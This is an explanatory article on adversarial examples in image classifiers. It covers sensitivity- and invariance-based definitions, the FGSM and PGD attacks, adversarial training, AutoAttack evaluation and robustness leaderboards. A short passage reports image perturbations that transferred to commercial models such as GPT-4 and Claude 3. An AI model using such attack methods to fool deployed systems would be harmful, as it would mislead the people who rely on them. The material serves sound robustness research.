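# Adversarial examples and semantic invariance in image classifiers

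## What are the two ways a classifier can disagree with a person?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled pictures, and the best match or exceed human accuracy on standard tests. They are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make the network misclassify them. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the familiar kind, in which the alteration can be too small for a person to see. People still put the picture in its original class, but the classifier puts it in another.

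In the opposite, less well-known failure, an image changes enough that people give it a new label, but the classifier's answer stays the same. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows both failures with a single handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of digits. The paper's classifier labels 98.64% of the test digits correctly. After a slight disturbance, it labels the digit an 8, although any reader still sees a 3. A different alteration turns the digit into an 8, but the classifier still answers 3.

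Most researchers call the slightly altered 3 a sensitivity-based (or perturbation-based) adversarial example, and the 3 that has become an 8 an invariance-based one. Tang and colleagues call the first a Type II attack and the second a Type I attack, after the statistical terms for false negatives and false positives.

### From pixels to an answer

A classifier receives a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a picture at the usual input size has 150,528. We can think of a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and of any alteration as a move from one point to another.

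The network is a chain of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₁. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class i is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

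A classifier discards information along this chain. ReLU turns both −1 and −7 into zero, and an ImageNet classifier reduces 150,528 input numbers to 1,000 scores and then to a single class. Many different pictures therefore get the same answer, as they should, since photographs of cats vary widely. This becomes a problem when the classifier gives the same answer to pictures with different meanings.

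The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which some output of the network would rise if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Training instead uses the gradient with respect to the weights, because it changes the weights, while an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the picture. The attacker can use the input gradient to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel to push the answer towards a chosen class, and many attack algorithms start with this gradient.

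### Who decides what a picture shows

To call a classifier's answer wrong, we need a right answer to compare it with. The literature calls the source of right answers the oracle. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) treats the oracle as a function o that gives every possible picture a class, and suggests a human decision-maker as an example. But most possible pictures look like television static, which no person would call a 7 or a goldfinch. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives its oracle one extra output, a "garbage class" written ⊥, for anything people would decline to label.

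The garbage class separates invariance-based examples from "fooling images", which are unrecognisable pictures that a classifier nonetheless assigns to a class with high confidence. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that fooling images are a less direct test of whether people and machines put the boundaries between classes in the same place. Developers train classifiers to tell objects from one another, but not necessarily from non-objects.

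In experiments, the oracle is a group of people and a voting rule. Tramèr and colleagues showed digits to 40 evaluators and accepted a new label when at least 70% of them agreed on it. For unmodified digits, all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. Reznik and colleagues collected ten judgments for each picture, each a choice between two class names. Their human benchmark predicted each person's choice from the majority view of the other participants. The voting rule matters for borderline pictures, because six votes out of ten settle the label under a simple majority but not under a 70% threshold.

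### Measuring the size of a change

Asking people about every altered picture is slow, so researchers usually limit the alteration by a number instead. They measure the difference between two pictures with a norm and allow only differences up to a bound, ε (epsilon). Carlini and Wagner describe the three in common use:

- the l0 norm counts the pixels that differ;
- the l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the differences;
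- the l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

These distances can differ greatly for the same change. Raising every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives an l∞ distance of 0.03, an l0 distance of 1,024 (every pixel) and an l2 distance of about 1.74. Changing one pixel of the original from black to white gives almost the same l2 distance, 1.73, but an l∞ distance of 1, the maximum possible, and an l0 distance of 1.

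In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use an l∞ bound of 8/255, which they call the most common choice for CIFAR-10. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained with an l∞ bound of 4/255. The field's standard score, robust accuracy, is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and continues to get right under every perturbation within such a bound. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. Salvatore and colleagues note that the resulting figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may yet succeed.

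All of this depends on using the norm as a proxy for human judgment. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar images look to people, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

### The definitions of 2018

Jacobsen and colleagues begin with the set of pictures that a network treats alike. For a picture x they define three such sets, which they call pre-images:

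- the layer pre-image: every picture with the same activations as x at layer i;
- the logit pre-image: every picture with the same logits as x;
- the argmax pre-image: every picture that gets the same final answer as x.

Each set is contained in the next. If two pictures produce identical activations at some layer, they also produce identical logits, because everything after that layer is a fixed calculation, and identical logits give the same answer. (The paper prints the second inclusion sign backwards, apparently by mistake.) The reverse does not hold, since two pictures can both get the answer "cat" with quite different logits. A match at the logits, or at an earlier layer, is therefore much stronger evidence that the network has lost a distinction than a match in the final answer.

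Jacobsen and colleagues next divide all possible changes into two sorts, using only the oracle's labels. A change is semantic if it alters the oracle's label and a nuisance if it does not. Shifting an object sideways or partly covering it would normally be a nuisance. The border between the two is hard to define for photographs, so they illustrate it with an artificial task that other researchers devised. The classifier must tell whether a point lies on the smaller or the larger of two concentric spheres. Rotating the point about the centre is a nuisance, and changing its distance from the centre is semantic. They then consider a classifier that computes this distance from all the coordinates except the last. It reaches perfect accuracy on sampled points, but changing the last coordinate can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the classifier's answer.

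With D for the classifier's answer, o for the oracle and x′ for the altered picture, the two kinds of adversarial example are these.

In a **sensitivity-based** adversarial example, an algorithm changes an input x into x′, and the classifier D gives a different answer, D(x′) ≠ D(x), which is wrong because it doesn't match the person's label, D(x′) ≠ o(x′). Requiring that an algorithm produce x′ from x excludes ordinary mistakes.

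In an **invariance-based** disagreement, the oracle's label changes, o(x′) ≠ o(x), but G(x′) = G(x). G can be the classifier's activations at a chosen layer, its logits or its final answer.

The sensitivity definition doesn't require the oracle's label to stay the same, though Jacobsen and colleagues state this requirement in their discussion. If an alteration turns a cat into a dog and the classifier's answer goes from "cat" to "truck", both formal conditions hold even though the picture's meaning has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by an overlapping team, adds o(x′) = o(x) to the definition. It also extends sensitivity to hidden layers, where the activations must change by more than a set amount.

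The same follow-up paper uses a trivial case to show why one definition is not enough. A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture has no sensitivity-based examples, but it is useless and as vulnerable to invariance-based examples as a classifier can be. A less trivial case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This step removes most small pixel changes, so the classifier is very robust in the l∞ sense. But the step can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one that they read as a 4, and the rest of the network then can't tell them apart.

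### A worked example with two numbers

Both failures can occur in an image with only two values, x₁ and x₂. Suppose a person labels the image positive or negative by the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂, while the classifier uses the sign of 0.1x₁ + 5x₂. Suppose also that in ordinary data x₁ is either 1 or −1 and x₂ stays within 0.01 of zero. The classifier then labels every ordinary image correctly, so testing on ordinary data would not reveal a problem.

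At (1, 0), the score is 0.1, and the person and the classifier both label the point "positive". The gradient of the score is (0.1, 5), so a small step in x₂ changes the score fifty times as much as an equal step in x₁. Moving to (1, −0.03) lowers the score to 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which flips the classifier's label. The new point is a sensitivity-based example because the person, who looks only at x₁, still labels it "positive".

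If the input instead moves from (1, 0) to (−1, 0.04), the person's answer changes to "negative". The classifier's score is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, exactly as before, so its answer stays the same too. This is an invariance-based example in the stricter sense, the counterpart of a match at the logits.

All inputs with a score of 0.1 lie on the line x₂ = 0.02 − 0.02x₁. This line is the pre-image of the score, and it crosses from the person's "positive" side to the "negative" side. Any formula that turns two numbers into one has lines of equal score, so the fault is the direction of the line, not its existence. If the classifier used x₁ alone as its score, the lines would be vertical, and moving along one would never change the meaning.

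Tang and colleagues use a different toy example, with three features. The person relies on features 1 and 2, while the classifier reaches 100% accuracy on the training data with features 1 and 3. Changing feature 3, which they call "unnecessary", produces a sensitivity-based example, while changing feature 2, which is "missing", produces an invariance-based one. In the two-number example, no feature is missing because x₁ does enter the score, but its weight is so small that a tiny change in x₂ cancels its effect. So a classifier can miss a change of meaning either because it doesn't use the relevant feature or because another change in the image offsets it.

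### The label depends on the starting picture

The point (−1, 0.04) can also be compared with (−1, 0), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier and the person both correctly answer "negative". Raising x₂ by 0.04 brings the score to 0.1 and changes the classifier's output to "positive", while the person still says "negative". The same point is therefore an invariance-based example relative to (1, 0) and a sensitivity-based example relative to (−1, 0).

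Jacobsen and colleagues made this point in general form in 2018. They write that when the size of the change is unlimited, the two definitions can yield the same picture, and the "key difference is the change of reference". So "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based" describe a pair of pictures, the original and the altered one, and neither term applies to a misclassified picture on its own. Tang and colleagues considered the same possibility, starting from a correctly classified 8 and altering it into an 8 that the classifier calls a 3. They replied that this needs a different starting example and so does not meet their definition of a Type I attack. That is correct by definition, but whether the two failures also have separate causes is an empirical question.

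### Why a later definition adds a bound

At the level of the final answer, the freedom to choose any starting picture makes invariance-based examples too easy to find. Tramèr and colleagues give the case of a correctly classified 8. Take any ordinary digit of another class that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. The oracle's label differs, the answer is the same, and the conditions on labels and answers are met, although the "attack" amounts to picking out an existing error. Requiring identical logits or activations, as the 2018 experiments did, largely avoids this, because an ordinary misclassified picture is very unlikely to match another on a thousand logits at once. Tramèr and colleagues were interested only in the final answer, so they required closeness instead. For a correctly classified x, a classifier f and an oracle O, their definitions read:

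- a sensitivity example has f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- an invariance example has f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The sensitivity definition does not include the oracle. Instead, Tramèr and colleagues explicitly assume that no change within ε alters the true label. If this assumption holds, sensitivity examples lie within ε and invariance examples lie only beyond it. In the two-number case with the l∞ norm, every input with a negative x₁ is more than 1 away from (1, 0). A bound of 0.05 around (1, 0) therefore includes the sensitivity example at (1, −0.03) but no invariance examples.

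If the bound is raised to 1.1, the assumption no longer holds, because the input (−0.1, 0) now falls within the bound. A person calls this input "negative", and so does the classifier, with a score of −0.01. This meets the definition of a sensitivity example, which is a failure, even though the classifier labeled the input correctly. No other bound fully fixes this, because the norm does not track meaning. A person would give (1, 5) the same label as (1, 0), even though it is much further from (1, 0) than (−0.1, 0) is.

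Results under the 2018 and 2020 definitions therefore describe different properties. A network can have pairs of very different pictures with identical logits and still have few invariance examples close to any given picture, or the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues note that their own work concerns a model's final classifications and implies nothing about its feature layers.

### Terms, and a table

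Whether invariance is a fault depends on what changed while the output stayed the same. Much of machine learning treats invariance as desirable, which causes confusion when the word describes a fault. Jacobsen and colleagues use "excessive semantic invariance" for a network's failure to respond to a change of meaning. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, use "semantic invariance" for a desirable property, that a language model gives an equivalent solution when someone rewords a problem without altering its content. The most stable of their seven models scored 79.6%. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) separates semantic from nuisance changes, as Jacobsen and colleagues do, but reserves "invariant" for stability under changes that preserve meaning.

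*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) sorts altered pictures without reference to any classifier. It divides the pictures within a given bound into an Oracle-Invariant set, where the true label stays the same, and an Oracle-Sensitive set, where it changes. These sets are the rows of the table below. The columns depend on the classifier, so the same altered picture can be an adversarial example for one network and harmless for another. The inputs in brackets come from the two-number case, starting at (1, 0).

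| | Classifier's answer stays the same | Classifier's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Oracle's label stays the same** | Correct: the classifier ignores a nuisance change (1, 0.01) | Sensitivity-based adversarial example (1, −0.03) |
| **Oracle's label changes** | Invariance-based adversarial example (−1, 0.04) | Correct if both change to the same class (−1, 0) |

With only two classes, the classifier's answers in the lower right cell are always correct. With more classes, the cell can also include errors that are neither of the two kinds, such as when an image of a cat is changed into a dog and the classifier labels it "truck".

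## How can an invisible change alter a classifier's answer?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and still mislabel a copy that looks identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they could always find a tiny change that made it misclassify a picture, and they called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Researchers had previously expected classifiers to behave smoothly, so that a change too small to see would not affect a correct label.

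### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a search. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by the l2 norm, that would make the network answer l. Every pixel also had to stay between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, to minimise a sum of two terms:

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

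The first term is small when the change is small, and the second is small when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the researchers adjusted it to find a small change that still produced l.

They ran this search on AlexNet, an early neural network for ImageNet. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every altered copy "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

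Random changes of a similar size rarely alter the classifier's answer, so the direction of a change matters much more than its size. One of the paper's MNIST networks misclassified only 1.54% of test digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of digits.

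Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. A smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples built to fool the network above, which in turn misclassified 6.6% of those built for the smaller one. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker without access to a network's weights can therefore sometimes fool it with examples built for a substitute. Transfer also suggests that the weakness isn't just an accident of one training run.

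### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Some researchers had guessed almost the opposite, that the networks are vulnerable because they are extremely nonlinear, so their outputs can change sharply between nearly identical pictures.

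Suppose a linear classifier computes a score from the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker may change each number by at most 4/255. To raise the score, the attacker increases every number with a positive weight and decreases every number with a negative one. Each change raises the score only slightly, but together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4. If the score is the difference between two classes' logits, a rise of 2.4 multiplies the odds in favour of one class by about 11.

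Now suppose the attacker flips a coin to decide whether each number goes up or down. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is 388 here, and the shift is about 0.006. The two altered pictures are equally far from the original in both l∞ and l2 distance, but the first moves the score about 388 times as far as the second.

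In general, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, where ε is the largest change to any one number, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The possible shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though no single pixel changes more. With the same m and ε, a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, would allow a shift of only 0.05.

A deep network has no single list of weights that connects pixels to scores. Near any given picture, however, the input gradient gives the same kind of information. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in an attack that they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

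x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many.

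The attack worked on many kinds of model. With ε = 0.1, a CIFAR-10 network got 87.15% of the altered pictures wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. In one example, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with changes only as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The MNIST attacks used ε = 0.25, which leaves visible grey marks, although people still read the digits easily. At that setting, the error rate of a plain linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Extreme nonlinearity can't explain this last result, because the classifier is linear.

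The linear explanation is less well supported for deep networks. A network with ReLU layers divides the space of possible pictures into many regions and computes a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to calculate exactly where a straight line between two pictures crosses from one region into another. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the path between them was more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

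That conclusion is fair if the linearity explanation is taken literally. But in a linear classifier, small changes to many input values can still add up to a large change in the output, and a gradient can point in a damaging direction even when the network doesn't stay linear all the way along it. Salvatore and colleagues list linearity as one of several proposed causes, along with high-dimensional geometry and a reliance on patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse.

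### Taking several steps

FGSM calculates the gradient once, at the original picture, and then moves as far as the bound allows. If the gradient changes along the way, some of the pixels end up moving in the wrong direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. Under an l∞ bound, it works as follows:

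1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit. Do the same for any value that has left the valid range from black to white.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

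Step 4 is the "projection". In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. The pixel can take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient's sign makes it brighter three times in a row, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the other pixels have changed enough by then to reverse the gradient's sign, the next step takes it back to 106.

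PGD can still get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere within the bound. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but these points had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

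### Training on the attacked pictures

An obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM, giving ordinary and altered pictures equal weight. On MNIST, the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as we would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

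Mądry and colleagues turned this idea into a single mathematical problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over pictures and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that makes the loss as high as possible for each picture. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. If the worst-case loss for a picture is low enough, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.

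Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of pictures, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to alter the pictures. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the inner search finds a true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

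Robustness depends on the attack used in training and on the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and a large ε, it learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but remained defenceless against PGD. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed under PGD training and assigned every picture to the same class. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes, because it must keep a whole box around each picture on the correct side.

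Their large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unmodified test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained version scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. These were large improvements for the time, since ordinary training gives almost no protection. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified pictures and 0% under attack.

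### Why testers combine several attacks

Measured robust accuracy fell from 56.1% to 45.8% because the attack improved, with no change to the network. This measurement is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a poor defence look good. A certified defence gives a proven lower bound.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common reasons why PGD fails. One is its fixed step size, which the tester has to choose and which can strongly affect the result. The other is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network's two highest logits are 3 and 1. If we multiply all its logits by 100, its answers stay the same, but the gap between these two grows from 2 to 200. The probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.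 The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though the network is as vulnerable as before. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against the original network, but dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust:

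- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a new loss, which divides the gap between the top logits by another gap between logits, so that multiplying all of them by a constant has no effect;
- FAB, an existing gradient-based attack with a different design;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and relies on querying the network, up to 5,000 times per picture.

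A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 pictures out of 100. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but if they fool it on entirely different pictures, the combined figure is 20%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

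AutoAttack is still the standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. It is also the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2020) because faulty tests often exaggerated robustness. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design to defeat one specific defence, and is meant to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

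### Where robust accuracy stands

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in four of the leaderboard's categories. These are the leaders in each (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes):

| Test and bound | Leading model | Accuracy on unmodified pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
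| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports a leaderboard figure of 44% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The best score has since risen by about 31 points, but an attacker can still fool the leading CIFAR-10 model on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise classify correctly.

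Reznik and colleagues give similar numbers for ImageNet. Their strongest network, a Swin-L, classified 79.7% of unmodified pictures correctly, 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks was wider for their weakest network, a ResNet-101, which scored 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 pictures, so chance alone could shift them by about three points either way.

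The leaderboard omits some higher ImageNet scores reported elsewhere, and Bunzel notes that its newest model dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, nearly nine points above the leaderboard's best. The network had a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier adversarially trained model, and was trained on more than a billion pictures. Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, because every update requires an attack first. Wang and colleagues shortened it by doing most of the training on small pictures with a one-step attack, then finishing with a short phase of full-size pictures and three-step attacks. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, after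 training with large numbers of artificially generated pictures.

Synthetic training pictures may also inflate some robustness scores. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that synthetic data helped most on test pictures that closely resembled pictures in that data. Training on only the roughly 1% of synthetic pictures most similar to the test pictures could give about the same robustness as training on the full set. If that is right, part of the measured progress may not carry over to new pictures.

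It is unclear how far robustness can still rise with larger models and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained a CIFAR-10 model that scored 74%, and fitted curves in which robustness grows with scale but levels off at about 90%. From a small test on the attacked pictures that fooled their best model, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. Changes within 8/255 can therefore sometimes alter the true label, contrary to the usual assumption, and a perfect score would require the classifier to give some pictures a label that people would reject.

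Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unmodified images. Bunzel compared them with standard models of the same architecture and found that accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the l∞ bound and 8.5 on ImageNet. These differences are estimates, because Bunzel took the standard models' figures from published papers and model collections rather than retraining the networks under matching conditions. Accuracy does not fall on every task. In MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training slightly reduced the error rate on unmodified digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

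### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models can answer questions about pictures or match them to written descriptions. CLIP, one of the best known, converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. An attacker can calculate how this score changes with each pixel (its gradient), just as with an ordinary classifier's logits. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples despite its broad training.

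Adversarial training can also work for models that combine images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used it first when CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and again when LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, learned to follow instructions. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness, with the models' general usefulness largely intact.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool others. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports image perturbations that transferred to closed commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Both models are now several generations old, so the result does not show how vulnerable their successors are.

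## What do invisible perturbations act on inside a network?

An attacker can use the gradient to find which pixels to change, but the gradient doesn't explain why a network responds to changes that people can't see. One explanation is that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Another is that a network stores more patterns than it can keep separate, so changing some disturbs others.

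### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for correct answers, so the classifier comes to rely on any pattern that predicts the label. An animal's ears are one such pattern, and a faint texture that means nothing to people could be another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that adversarial perturbations can work by reversing patterns that mean nothing to people. The altered picture then contains real evidence for the wrong class, but people don't notice it.

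The definitions cover a two-class task, where the label y is 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is an average, as before.

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- A useful feature is **robust** if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each picture: E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
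- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it meets the first condition but its worst-case correlation is negative.

The two-number images from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose that x₁ always equals the label and x₂ always equals 0.01 times the label. Either number predicts the label perfectly. After scaling, the two features are x₁ and 100x₂, and each has a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can change each number by 0.05 reduces the first feature's correlation to 0.95. The same change moves the second feature by 5, so its correlation falls from 1 to −4. (A feature can also be too robust, if it survives changes that alter the true label.)

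Relying on such a feature can be the best way to maximise accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, centred on μ and −μ. If the inputs vary independently, the most accurate classifier gives input i a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is its standard deviation. An input with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 1. An input with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 is equally informative but gets a weight of 100, so the same small change moves the classifier's score a hundred times as far. In this model, adversarial training has the same effect as assuming a larger spread for every input. This affects inputs with a narrow spread most and lowers their weights.

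### Filtering out the fragile patterns

Nobody can list all the features in a set of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained classifiers as filters. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and rebuilt each training picture x as follows:

1. Pick another training picture at random.
2. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the last layer before the logits nearly match those of x.
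3. Give the result the label of x.

The new picture should contain the features of x that the robust classifier uses. Everything else comes from the random starting picture and is unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures without any attacks and tested it on ordinary pictures. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one.

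| How the classifier was trained | Unmodified test pictures | Under attack, l2 0.25 | Under attack, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by a standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by a robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

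Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. But training on the filtered pictures gave much less protection than adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between filtered and ordinary pictures. Under the weaker attack, the classifier scored about 62% on filtered test pictures and 48% on ordinary ones.

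### Learning from labels that look wrong

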